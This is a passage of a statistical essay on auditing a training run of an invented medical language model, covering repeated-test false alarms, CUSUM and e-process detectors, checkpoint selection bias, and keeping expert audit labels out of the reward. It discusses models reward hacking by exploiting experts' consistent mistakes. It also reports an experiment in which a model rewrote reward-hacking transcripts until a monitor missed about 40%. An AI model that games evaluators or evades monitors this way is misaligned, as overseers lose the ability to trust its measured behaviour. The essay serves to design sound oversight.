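Some assumptions of Duncan's model fit a factory better than a training run. It treats each sample as an independent chance to detect a fault, but audits that share a baseline also share its sampling error. It assumes a single sudden shift of known size, so it doesn't cover faults that grow slowly. It also assumes that a fault is equally likely at any moment in an indefinitely long run, whereas the risk in training probably changes as the trained model moves away from its starting point. *A general model for the optimal economic design of X¯ charts* (Del Castillo and Montgomery, 1996) extends Duncan's model to production runs of finite length, which is closer to the developer's situation. Unlike most factory products, most checkpoints are never released, so whatever interval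 the formula recommends, the experts should also audit the checkpoint that the developer intends to release.

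## How can audits be repeated without raising false alarms?

Auditors can limit false alarms across repeated audits by choosing one false-alarm rate for the whole training run and setting their thresholds to stay within it. For a few planned audits, a stricter threshold for each test is enough. Each audit may be too small to detect slow growth in the approval-support gap, so auditors should also add up the evidence from successive audits.

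### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose the invented medical model's gap never changes, and auditors test for a change at 20 checkpoints with a 5% false-alarm rate each time. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

The tests usually aren't independent, because auditors compare every checkpoint with the same baseline audit of the starting model. If all the audits are the same size and use separate prompts, any two comparisons have a correlation of 0.5, and the probability of at least one false alarm during a run falls to about 42%. But the average number of false alarms is still one per run, so they come in clusters. If the baseline sample happens to show too small a gap, many later checkpoints will seem to have a wider one. Several alarms against one baseline are therefore weaker evidence of a real change than they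 appear to be.

Experiments with language models show similar error rates. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked their ranking 200 times as the answers came in. Standard methods with a nominal 5% error rate wrongly ranked some models above others in 30–51% of runs, compared with less than 4% when they made a single planned check. A test designed for repeated checking was wrong in 1.6% of runs. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated an ordinary test after every new observation to detect changes in automated judges. This raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged data streams on one dataset and 67% on another.

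### Stricter thresholds for planned audits

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 20 audits, each test gets 0.25% instead of 5%, and the threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to 3.02. The correction works however the tests are correlated. To keep 80% power, each audit needs more labels by a factor of

$$\frac{(3.02+0.84)^2}{(1.96+0.84)^2}\approx 1.9$$

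With five audits the factor is only 1.5, so the correction strengthens the case for a few large audits. If 3,000 labels are split into 20 audits of 150 answers, the correction raises the minimum detectable change from 14 points to more than 19. With five audits of 600, the increase is from 7 points to 8.6.

Auditors have to fix the number of audits in advance, unless they divide the 5% false-alarm probability into an endless series of shrinking shares. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) compared two ways to do this on a growing sample. Halving the share at every test shrank it so fast that the confidence intervals stopped narrowing even as data accumulated. Making the $i$-th share proportional to $1/i^2$ worked better. However, the first test then gets 3% and the twentieth 0.008%, so keeping the option of endless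 audits still makes later audits much less sensitive.

Bonferroni wastes some power when successive tests reuse the same data. *Group-sequential plans*, which statisticians developed for clinical trials, take this overlap into account. They suit an audit in which experts label answers from one checkpoint in batches and stop once the result is clear. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, compare the usual thresholds for five equally spaced analyses:

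- A Pocock plan requires a p-value below about 0.016 at every analysis.
- A Peto plan requires 0.001 at the first four and 0.05 at the last.
- An O'Brien-Fleming plan is extremely strict at first and relaxes to about 0.04 at the end.

A Bonferroni correction would set the significance threshold at 0.01 every time. In a three-analysis example in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, the maximum sample for a Pocock plan is 15% larger than a fixed sample with the same power, while the maximum for an O'Brien-Fleming plan is only 1.6% larger. But if the effect is as large as planned, the Pocock plan often stops early and uses 72% of the fixed sample on average.

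These plans fix the number of analyses. *Alpha spending*, which Lan and DeMets introduced, fixes a curve instead. If $t$ is the fraction of the planned information collected so far, the curves for a total rate of 5% are

$$\alpha_{\text{Pocock}}(t)=0.05\,\ln\bigl(1+(e-1)t\bigr)\qquad \alpha_{\text{OBF}}(t)=2\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt t}\right)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each curve gives the total false-alarm probability that the plan may have used by that time. Halfway through, this is 3.1% for the Pocock-like curve and 0.6% for the other. Auditors can then analyse the labels at any $t$, but they have to fix the curve and the maximum sample in advance, and the timing can't depend on the results. Ho and Thomas (2026), in *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)*, point out that extending a test, or timing an analysis around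 a promising trend, breaks the guarantee. An auditor who orders another 200 labels because the last result was almost significant has done exactly this.

A group-sequential plan can also cover several checkpoints by pooling all labels collected since the baseline, but it then tests the average gap. If the gap jumps by 20 points just before the last of five equally sized audits, the average rises by only 4 points.

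### Results that stay valid at any time

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, updated as labels arrive, that all contain the true value together with a stated probability. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, write the requirement as

$$P(\text{the interval at } t \text{ contains the true value, for every } t\ge 1)\ge 1-\alpha$$

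An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of covering the true value only at a single sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence has a 95% chance of covering it at every sample size simultaneously, so auditors don't have to decide beforehand how many times to check the results or how many samples to collect, and they can stop for any reason.

The cost is wider intervals. Since $D$, approval minus support for one answer, is always between −1 and 1, one of Howard and colleagues' formulas gives the gap after $t$ answers as

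$$\bar D_t\pm 1.7\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2t)+0.72\ln(10.4/\alpha)}{t}}$$

With 600 answers and $\alpha$ = 5%, this formula gives an interval of plus or minus 16.7 points, compared with 3.5 for an ordinary interval. The interval is wider mostly because the formula allows for the largest possible variance, 1, whereas the invented model's variance is 0.19. Howard and colleagues recommend the formula only when simplicity is essential, and one of their better bounds stays less than twice as wide as the ordinary interval.

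These methods roughly double the maximum number of labels needed. Schultzberg (2026), in *A closed-form sample size correction for always-valid inference with optional stopping*, calculated the maximum sample needed for 80% power under three of them. It is 1.9 to 2.3 times the fixed sample for a one-sided false-alarm rate of 2.5%, which matches one direction of the tests used so far, and 2.1 to 2.6 times for a rate of 5%. At the 2.5% rate, detecting the invented model's 10-point gap would take up to about 285–345 answers instead of 150, though the auditors would often be able to stop sooner.

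An automated judge can offset part of the increase in human labels that repeated looks require. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses judges both to choose which items people should label and to correct the estimate. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, this method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best competing method. An ordinary 95% interval of that width needs at most about 385 labels, even without a judge, but it is valid for only one planned look.

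For a series of checkpoints, Podkopaev and Ramdas offer a simple alarm rule. Let $U_0$ be an upper confidence bound on the baseline gap, $L_t$ a lower confidence sequence for the gap since then, and $\varepsilon$ the largest increase the developer is willing to ignore. The auditors raise an alarm when

$$L_t>U_0+\varepsilon$$

If the baseline bound and the confidence sequence each fail with probability 2.5%, the whole run has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The baseline's 2.5% counts only once, however many later audits rely on that baseline. When the gap changes between checkpoints, though, $L_t$ describes its running average, so this rule is also slow to detect late jumps.

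Another tool is the *e-process*, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. It starts at 1. If the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the auditors stop, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Auditors who raise an alarm when it reaches 20 therefore have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, even if they check after every answer. *CELEUS* (2026) uses this rule in model evaluations where each human judgment is expensive.

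Auditors can test whether the gap exceeds 10 points by multiplying the current value by $1+\lambda(D-0.10)$ after each answer, where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. With $\lambda$ = 0.25, they multiply by 1.225 for an approved but unsupported answer, by 0.725 for a supported answer that raters rejected, and by 0.975 when approval and support match. If the gap is exactly 10 points, these multipliers average 1. The auditors can change $\lambda$ in response to earlier answers but have to set it before they see the next one.

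### Adding up small deviations

An e-process remembers everything since the start. If the gap is small at first, the value falls far below 1, and later growth must make up the loss before it can raise an alarm. A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, avoids this by discarding losses. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, build one from the same multipliers:

$$C_k=L_k\times\max(C_{k-1},1)$$

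Here $L_k$ is the product of all the multipliers in audit $k$, and $C_0$ is 0. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which explains the name.

The table shows eight audits of 150 answers each from the invented model, whose gap slowly widens. "Unsupported" counts the approved answers that experts found unsupported, and "rejected" counts the supported answers that raters rejected.

| Audit | Unsupported | Rejected | Observed gap | $L_k$ | E-process | CUSUM |
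|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 9 | 7.3 points | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 23 | 7 | 10.7 points | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 25 | 6 | 12.7 points | 1.14 | 0.09 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 27 | 5 | 14.7 points | 2.42 | 0.22 | 2.76 |
| 5 | 28 | 5 | 15.3 points | 3.04 | 0.67 | 8.39 |
| 6 | 29 | 5 | 16.0 points | 3.82 | 2.58 | 32.1 |
| 7 | 29 | 4 | 16.7 points | 5.14 | 13.3 | 165 |
| 8 | 30 | 6 | 16.0 points | 3.57 | 47.3 | 588 |

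In the first audit, raters and experts agree on 121 answers, so $L_1$ is $1.225^{20}\times0.725^{9}\times0.975^{121}$, or 0.15. The CUSUM is now below 1, so it restarts from 1 at the second audit and becomes 1 × 0.54 = 0.54. It restarts again at the third audit and becomes 1.14. Because it is now above 1, it carries over to the next three audits, giving 1.14 × 2.42 = 2.76, 2.76 × 3.04 = 8.39 and 8.39 × 3.82 = 32.1. It crosses 20 at the sixth audit, while the e-process crosses 20 only at the eighth. No single audit would have raised an alarm, because the widest gap is only 1.9 standard errors above 10 points.

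With a threshold of 20, the e-process has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, while the CUSUM is only guaranteed to run for at least 20 audits on average before raising one. That average alone doesn't rule out a false alarm in most 20-audit runs. Shin and colleagues note that the CUSUM may do much better than guaranteed. They recommend the closely related Shiryaev-Roberts rule when auditors can't calibrate a threshold from past data. That rule replaces $\max(C_{k-1},1)$ with $C_{k-1}+1$, so it never raises an alarm later than the CUSUM does at the same threshold. Here it reaches 24 at the fifth audit.

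Auditors who want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole run can still restart the evidence at each audit by dividing one initial stake among all the possible starting points, as Shin and colleagues do. For 20 planned audits, this is equivalent to raising the Shiryaev-Roberts threshold from 20 to 400. In the example, the alarm then comes at the seventh audit, still one audit earlier than with the e-process.

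A CUSUM requires the auditors to fix a reference gap, a rule for the bets and a threshold. A bet of 0.25 suits a gap that grows to about 15 points, and smaller increases need smaller bets. The reference is the hardest to choose because auditors normally have to estimate the baseline gap, which the example treats as known to be 10 points. If 600 baseline answers showed a gap of 10 points, the 97.5% upper bound would be about 13.5. With 13.5 as the reference, the CUSUM for the same eight audits would never exceed 1.5.

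The baseline should therefore have more labels than any later audit. If $k$ audits of equal size will each be compared with it, the difference is most precise when the baseline is $\sqrt{k}$ times the size of each audit, or just over twice the size for five audits. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends Shin and colleagues' approach to cases where the distribution before the change is unknown.

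### What to do when there is no alarm

All of these methods limit false alarms, but none guarantees that a harmful change will raise an alarm. In Li's example, a Page-Hinkley detector, a classical kind of cumulative-sum chart, raised false alarms in 8% of unchanged streams on one dataset, within its 10% limit. It also raised an alarm in only 8% of streams after a real update to the judge model, so it was useless for detecting a change of that size. An e-process on the same data detected the update 97% of the time.

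Even a sensitive method can take a long time to raise an alarm. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, monitored a question-answering model with one true label and 15 synthetic ones at each time step. They made the questions harder from step 200, and the model's average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The method raised an alarm at around step 500, and a version without synthetic labels did so at about step 530. The delay also tends to be longer when the harm is smaller, as *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for its own method.

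A developer who needs evidence that the gap is acceptable should instead continue training only while the upper confidence bound on the gap is below a limit set in advance. Too few labels then lead to a pause instead of unjustified confidence. Suppose the limit for the invented model is 15 points and the true gap is 10. With 150 answers, the one-sided 95% upper bound averages about 15.9 points, so the model would pass only 40% of the time. It takes about 470 answers to raise the pass rate to 80%.

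Under this rule, if the gap crosses the limit and stays above it, the next audit has at most a 5% chance of letting training continue, no matter how many audits came before. But each additional audit makes an unnecessary pause more likely. A model with a steady 10-point gap and an 80% chance of passing each audit has only a 33% chance of passing five in a row. Raising that to 80% would need about 850 answers per audit.

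Auditors can keep adding labels until the upper bound falls below the limit, provided the bound comes from an upper confidence sequence. An ordinary upper bound would give a bad checkpoint repeated chances to pass. Auditors can also set two boundaries, so that experts stop early if the evidence clearly favours either conclusion. Ho and Thomas report that such a test reduced the sample by a median of 45.5% across product experiments at the software company Atlassian. More than three quarters of the decisions came from the boundary for "no worthwhile effect". Audits could save labels in the same way if most checkpoints are acceptable.

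### What should an alarm trigger?

An alarm should first prompt auditors to draw a fresh sample from the same checkpoint, because chance may have produced or exaggerated the apparent change. Ciolino and colleagues simulated a trial of a treatment that had no effect. Partway through, 45 of 143 patients had recovered in one group and 29 of 143 in the other, a significant difference (p = 0.042). By the end, the groups still differed by 16 patients, but the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.212).

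To confirm an alarm, the auditors need fresh labels for both the suspicious checkpoint and the baseline. If the first alarm was due to chance and all the samples are the same size, reusing the old baseline will wrongly confirm the alarm about 18% of the time, because an unluckily low baseline affects both tests. A new baseline reduces this to 2.5%. Confirming a 10-point increase takes about 300 fresh answers from each of the two models. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a cheaper form of confirmation, in which an automated monitor counts a suspicious checkpoint only if later checkpoints provide compatible evidence. Because this requires waiting while training continues, it is better for finding when a problem began than for deciding whether to stop training.

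If the audit relies on an automated judge, the auditors also need to rescore old answers to check whether the judge has changed. Li's experiments with these *anchors*, which have fixed human labels, suggest that auditors need many of them and have to rescore them often. In 60 runs with a simulated judge change on one dataset, Li's monitor correctly attributed every alarm to the judge when it had 200 anchors and rescored one for every five new items. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 new items, it wrongly attributed the alarm to the system in 48 of 60 runs. Auditors can avoid this error by rescoring the whole anchor set before anyone acts on an alarm.

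While the experts label the fresh sample, training can continue if continuing by mistake would waste only computing time, but the developer shouldn't release any checkpoint from the affected period. If the fresh sample confirms that the gap has grown, the auditors should check whether the unsupported-approval rate has also risen, since the gap can widen while the model's evidence improves. If the rate has risen, that is a good reason to stop training and return to an earlier checkpoint. If the fresh sample doesn't confirm the alarm, the auditors can reset the chart and continue, provided that the upper bound is still below the limit.

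The developer should write these steps down before the first audit. For clinical trials, Ciolino and colleagues recommend treating statistical boundaries as guidance for an independent board rather than as binding rules, because the board may know of other relevant evidence. The same flexibility is reasonable for an audit, but the person who can overrule an alarm shouldn't be responsible for meeting the release date.

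## Why must audit labels stay out of the reward, and how do they leak in?

An audit label is one expert's verdict on one answer, collected to measure the model and not to train it. If a developer rewards the model for favorable verdicts, it learns to produce whatever the experts pass, including the unsupported answers they miss. Later verdicts from the same experts overstate how many of its answers are supported. A weaker form of this bias can arise when developers use audit results to make training decisions, even if no label enters the reward.

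### What training does to the verdicts

Experts pass 71% of the hypothetical medical model's answers. Supported answers account for 66.5 percentage points of that, and unsupported answers for the other 4.5. Suppose the developer uses the experts' verdicts as the reward, and training removes every answer they would reject. Then 66.5/71, or about 94%, of the remaining answers are supported.

That is a large improvement on 70%, but a new audit by the same experts would put support at 100%. They can't recognise any of the unsupported answers left in the model's output, so their specificity on this model has fallen from 85% to zero, although the experts haven't changed. The reward also no longer separates supported answers from unsupported ones. If persuasive unsupported answers grew from 6% of the output to 20%, the experts would still pass everything.

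This example assumes that the experts always make the same mistake on the same answer. Random mistakes are much less dangerous, because a model can't learn to trigger them, and a reward with only random errors still favours supported answers on average. Real experts presumably make both kinds of mistake, and training teaches the model to exploit the consistent ones.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general mechanism. An evaluator reduces a complicated goal to a simple score, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score. Training then pushes the model towards whichever high-scoring answers are easiest to produce. Retraining the evaluator on the model's new output doesn't always help, because the two can develop the same blind spots.

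Repeated feedback can make a monitor much easier to fool, as the AI developer Anthropic found in an experiment described in its 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that looks for reward hacking, meaning cheating on a task to earn reward. The researchers had the model rewrite transcripts of such cheating so that the monitor would be less likely to flag them. With a single attempt, detection rates fell by 1–60%, but every hack remained above the threshold for a severe issue. When the model had up to ten rounds of five variants each and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train against the monitor. That reason wouldn't apply to a developer who put the monitor in the reward, and reinforcement learning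 makes far more than 50 attempts. Specialists reading medical sources may be harder to fool than an automated monitor, but they can still be fooled.

### Selecting with a test and training on it

A developer can also use an audit to choose among models whose training made no use of it. This is much safer. Suppose that 10% of candidate models are good, which might mean that their unsupported-approval rate is below some limit, and that a test gives the right result for 90% of good models and 90% of bad ones. Of 100 candidates, 9 of the 10 good ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 bad ones:

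$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1}=50\%$$

Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. If a small change would let each failing bad model pass while remaining bad, training will probably make that change. Nearly every candidate then passes, but still only about 10% are good, so passing doesn't help identify the good ones. This is less certain than the 50% figure because it depends on the path training takes. Training on a test can also produce real improvement, as it did when the experts' verdicts raised support to 94%.

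The 50% figure holds only if the test hasn't influenced the process that produces the candidates, and the developer throws away each failure and starts again with an unrelated idea. The developer must also accept any candidate that passes, rather than try for the highest possible score. Under these conditions, the number of candidates that fail first doesn't change the figure. On average the developer needs five or six candidates to get one pass, which is expensive if each candidate is a full training run.

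In practice, developers are more likely to look at what failed and adjust it. If they patch one failed model in ten so that it passes without improving, and discard the other failures, the probability that a passing model is good drops from 50% to 35%. If they patch half of the failures, it drops to 16%. The more closely developers base each new attempt on the last result, the more selection resembles training.

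Good models may be much rarer than in the first example, and tests much worse. If 1% of candidates are good and a good model is only twice as likely to pass as a bad one, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being good. Selection still helps here, but not enough to rely on. Several independent tests would help a lot. In the first example, a model that passed two independent tests would have a 90% chance of being good. But two panels of physicians with similar training will tend to miss the same things, so a second panel probably adds less than this.

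The candidates may not be independent either. Ten checkpoints from one training run share a reward model and its flaws, so they could easily all be bad for the same reason. Selecting among them can avoid the worst stages of the run, but it can't find a good model if the run never produced one.

### How audit results reach the reward indirectly

The most direct leak is reuse. Expert verdicts are expensive, so someone who needs more data for the reward model may add old audit labels to its training set. Most other leaks pass on much less information, but they are harder to notice because each looks like good practice.

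GopherCite's reward model, for example, learned from contractors' ratings, but the researchers' own judgments also shaped it. Menick and colleagues kept only contractors who agreed with them on at least 85% of preferences in a quality check. They also decided when to stop training the reward model by how well it predicted preferences on questions they had rated themselves. Both were reasonable ways to get a more careful reward, and contractors supplied the ratings in the final evaluation. But if the researchers had acted as expert auditors, they would have been checking a model trained on a reward chosen for its agreement with them, and quotes that misled them would have been more likely to keep earning reward.

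Using audit results to pick one of 16 stopping points leaks at most four bits, the equivalent of four yes/no answers, whereas putting 600 audit labels in the training data could leak up to 600 bits. Early stopping is therefore a much smaller leak, though a project may make dozens of such choices. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists stopping checks and hyperparameter tuning among the common ways that developers reuse test data. Hyperparameters are settings such as the weight of the KL penalty. A developer who tries three weights and keeps the one with the best audit result has used the audit to shape the model.

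Changes to the raters' guidelines are a harder case. Suppose the first audit finds that the medical model often cites trials in young adults for advice about elderly patients, and the developer tells raters to check each trial's population. The new ratings then train the model to stop making this mistake, as the developer should want, but the stricter guidelines also change what approval means. If raters now reject a third of the unsupported answers they used to approve, the model's approval falls from 80% to 75% and its gap from 10 points to 5, although the model hasn't changed. To keep the series comparable, some raters should keep judging a sample under the old guidelines. Training on the new ratings also removes mistakes the audit could find and leaves those it couldn't, so the experts' specificity may be lower at the next checkpoint.

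Leakage can also occur through shared prompts. If the audit's questions also appear in training, the model may have practised on them, and its support rate will be higher on the audit than on users' questions. Removing identical questions isn't enough, because two differently worded questions to a medical model, for example, could both depend on the same paragraph of one guideline. Menick and colleagues dropped a test question if the question, its answer or its source Wikipedia article appeared in the training set. Anthropic excludes public test sets from training by searching for canary strings, unique markers that dataset makers insert so that others can filter the data out. It also avoided building close copies of its alignment evaluations for training.

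Information can also leak through people. If a physician rates answers for the reward model and later audits the result, the model has already learned from that physician's mistakes. Even former raters can pass on their habits if they train the auditors. Similarly, in its 2022 guidance on devices that mark possible abnormalities in medical images, the US Food and Drug Administration advises that the clinicians who establish whether each image shows disease should not also read the images with the device's help.

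### Leaks that nobody intended

Audit labels can leak into the reward through a software error, even when a rule forbids using them there. Anthropic had decided not to reward or penalise most of its models' written reasoning, so that it would remain useful for monitoring. But a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models. The leaked material was reasoning text, not expert verdicts, but the error shows how a signal meant only for monitoring can reach the reward in a large project.

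Anthropic later admitted that it had found more sources of leaked reasoning after believing it had removed almost all of them. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the company's August estimates of the share of trained episodes with leaked reasoning: 5.1% for Mythos Preview, and between 0.2% and 2.7% for five other models.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* proposes two checks that take little effort. (CoT is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) In the first, a person reads exactly what the reward code received in 100 random episodes. This would almost always catch a leak in 8% of episodes, but would catch a leak in 0.27% of episodes only about 24% of the time. In the second, the developer changes only the protected text in many episodes and sees whether the rewards change.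 This check is easy to adapt to an audit. The developer flips the stored expert verdicts and recalculates the rewards, which should all stay the same. Redwood Research guesses that someone could have noticed the error in a few hours, and that one person could have built a process to catch most faulty training environments in a couple of weeks.

Neither check can detect a leak through people's decisions, because those change the training set-up before any reward is calculated.

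### The best of ten checkpoints

Using an audit to choose a checkpoint makes the chosen checkpoint look better than it is, even if training never used the labels. Suppose ten checkpoints of the invented model all have 70% support, and experts audit 150 different answers from each. The standard error of each result is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/150}$, or 3.7 points. The developer chooses the checkpoint with the highest result. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the chosen checkpoint will appear to have about 75.8% support, with the extra 5.8 points due entirely to chance.

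The table gives the average overstatement for equally good checkpoints with separate prompts.

| Checkpoints compared | 150 answers each | 600 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 4.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 5.8 points | 2.9 points |
| 20 | 7.0 points | 3.5 points |

Making the audits larger reduces the overstatement more than comparing fewer checkpoints does. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint also reduces it, because an easy set of prompts then raises all the scores equally and doesn't affect which checkpoint wins. If verdicts on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5 between checkpoints, the overstatement for ten audits of 150 falls from 5.8 points to 4.1. That figure includes only the error from choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint. If the shared prompts happen to be easy, all ten results are too high.

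GopherCite's headline result may include a small effect of this kind. The best two versions that Menick and colleagues tested on 115 factual questions scored 80.0% and 74.8%. If the two were equally good, reporting the higher score would overstate that version's quality by about 2 points on average, or slightly less because both versions answered the same questions.

Developers can still use audits to choose a checkpoint. If the true support rates of the ten checkpoints have a standard deviation of 3 points, the checkpoint with the best result in audits of 150 will be about 2.9 points better than average, but it will look 7.4 points better. To avoid reporting this inflated gain, the developer should audit the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts and report only the new result. That result is right on average because the second sample played no part in the choice.

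A fresh sample corrects for luck but not for consistent mistakes by the experts. In the earlier example of increasingly persuasive evidence, the experts pass 71.0% of answers from a checkpoint with 70% true support and 71.2% from a later one with only 65%. With enough labels, the developer would choose the worse checkpoint, and a new audit by similar experts would confirm the choice. Selecting checkpoints by audit therefore favours errors the experts miss, as training on audit labels does. The effect is far weaker than in training because selection acts on ten candidates rather than millions of answers, but a developer who compares hundreds of model versions can't ignore it.

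### Can one labelled sample serve many times?

New labels for every decision are expensive, but statisticians have a method for safely getting many answers from one set of data. In machine learning, a *holdout* is data that a developer keeps out of training to test the trained model. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains that an ordinary holdout score is accurate only if the model is independent of the holdout data, and a team that changes its model after seeing a score makes the model depend on that data. He warns that a company's internal benchmark can become unreliable if the company repeatedly uses it to test improvements.

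Dwork and colleagues showed how large the error can be. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 that looked strongest in the training data. No classifier could exceed 50% accuracy on new records, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout because the analyst had used the holdout to choose the attributes.

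Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst submits a question $\phi$, such as whether a classifier labels a record correctly, and the algorithm compares the average of $\phi$ in the two sets:

$$\left|\,\overline{\phi}_{\text{holdout}}-\overline{\phi}_{\text{training}}\right|>T+\text{noise}$$

If the difference is below the threshold, the algorithm returns the training average, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout. If the difference is above the threshold, the algorithm returns the holdout average plus random noise and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the coin-toss experiment, the algorithm gave roughly correct accuracies. In theory, it can use a holdout of $n$ records to answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with $n$, as long as the number of questions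 on which the analyst has overfitted the training data grows no faster than about $n^2$.

Thresholdout doesn't carry over well to an audit of changing checkpoints. It assumes a fixed set of records on which a computer can evaluate any new question, but a new checkpoint produces new answers, and the old verdicts don't apply to them. Experts would have to read those answers before the algorithm could calculate anything, so reuse would save no expert time. Only the prompts could be reused, and new ones are usually easy to get. Thresholdout also needs a training average to compare with, which an audit that keeps its labels out of training doesn't have.

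Even if these assumptions held, the method would ensure only that the holdout average is close to the average over all possible records. In an audit, that average is the share of answers experts *would* pass. If the model has learned to exploit experts' mistakes, this can be far from the share of answers that are supported.

The proven guarantee also requires far more data than a typical audit has. For ten questions, the smallest possible budget, and an error of at most 5 points with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 4 million holdout records. A standard bound for fresh samples gives about 1,200 per question, or 12,000 in all. Dwork and colleagues say their theoretical settings aren't meant for direct use. In their experiment, 10,000 records were enough, but a typical audit has only a few hundred answers.

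Reusing labels makes more sense for developing an automated judge. The answers and expert verdicts stay fixed, so a computer can test each new version of the judge on them without further expert work. But if a developer tries 20 versions on 300 stored verdicts, and each version's true rate of agreement with the experts is 85%, the best will appear to agree up to 4 points more often than it really does. Auditors should therefore correct the judge's errors using labels that played no part in tuning it. Otherwise the correction will tend to be too small.

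A simpler idea from the same research is to reveal as little as possible. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a mechanism that releases only yes/no answers. Dwork and colleagues prove that $k$ such answers raise the probability of a misleading result by a factor of at most $2^k$, because the analyst could have seen at most $2^k$ different sequences of answers. If each test on a fixed dataset has a 0.1% chance of wrongly passing a model chosen in advance, five earlier yes/no answers raise this to at most 3.2%. An exact support rate from 150 audited answers can take 151 values, so five such rates allow about 80 billion sequences and the bound is useless. An auditor who reuses prompts can therefore tell the developer only whether a checkpoint passed.

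### Keeping the audit separate

The FDA's 2022 guidance addresses the reuse of scarce expert-labelled data. It discourages testing an image-reading algorithm on old cases if the algorithm has had any training since the last test. For developers who still want to reuse cases, it recommends drawing them at random from a database that keeps growing, setting a small limit on how often each case can appear, and using new readers for each study. It also recommends a *firewall*, under which nobody connected with developing the algorithm may see the test data and only summary results leave the assessment team.

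Auditors should draw their prompts from users' questions after the developer has fixed the training set, and remove any that share a source with it. The experts should not have written rating guidelines or rated answers for the reward. The audit team should store the prompts, answers and verdicts where the training software and the people who run it can't read them. A small company may have only one specialist available both to rate answers for the reward and to audit. It would then be better to hire outside experts for the final audit and accept some overlap in the earlier ones than to have some in every audit.

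When audit details are kept secret, a developer who learns only that support has fallen doesn't know what to fix. Anthropic addresses this by keeping three sets of data apart. It treats its monitoring and audits as a test set, and doesn't train or repeatedly tune against them. When an audit reveals a problem, the researchers build a simple new test that reproduces it, and develop fixes against that test. The training data for the fix comes from a third source that resembles neither the audit nor the new test. The researchers also try to find the cause of subtle problems before acting, and have left some issues alone because they hadn't investigated them enough to justify a fix.

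For the medical model, the auditors could show the developer a random 50 of the 600 audited answers after calculating the results. If many of the 50 cite trials in the wrong age group, the developer can write new test questions about mismatched populations, and separate training examples about other mismatches, such as pregnancy or kidney disease. The prompts for those 50 answers are never used in the audit again, and the other 550 answers stay hidden from the developer. If support improves on fresh audit prompts as well as on the developer's own test, the model has probably learned something general. The audits still influence training, but through a person's explanation of the problem, which conveys much less about the experts' individual mistakes than their verdicts would.

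The FDA also recommends logging each use of the test data, including who used it, the conditions and the summary results. An audit's log should include every decision that the results influenced, such as a changed penalty, a rejected checkpoint or a new sentence in the guidelines, and the alternatives the developer considered. Without the alternatives, nobody can tell later whether the released checkpoint was the only candidate, so that its audit result is likely to be about right, or the best of ten, so that the result is likely to be almost 6 points too high.

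If some prompts have to appear more than once, auditors should report results separately for old and new prompts, as the FDA advises for reused cases. A higher support rate on the old prompts suggests they have leaked, but this comparison can detect only large leaks. With 150 old and 150 new prompts, it takes a difference of about 15 points to reach 80% power. With 600 of each, it takes a difference of about 7 points.

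The most important safeguard is a sealed final sample. Before training starts, the audit team sets aside prompts that nobody will use until the developer has chosen the checkpoint to release and can no longer change it. That checkpoint then answers the prompts, and experts who have taken no part in the project judge the answers.

A sealed sample can be used for only one test. If the checkpoint fails and the developer trains it further or picks another, the failed result has influenced the next candidate, and retesting on the same prompts would be another round of selection on them. The developer should therefore seal several batches at the start, which costs little because experts are needed only when someone opens a batch. New batches still give a bad model repeated chances to pass by luck, so the developer should set the number of attempts in advance and tighten the passing standard to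 match, or publish the failures along with the pass.

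## When is it better to train on expert labels?

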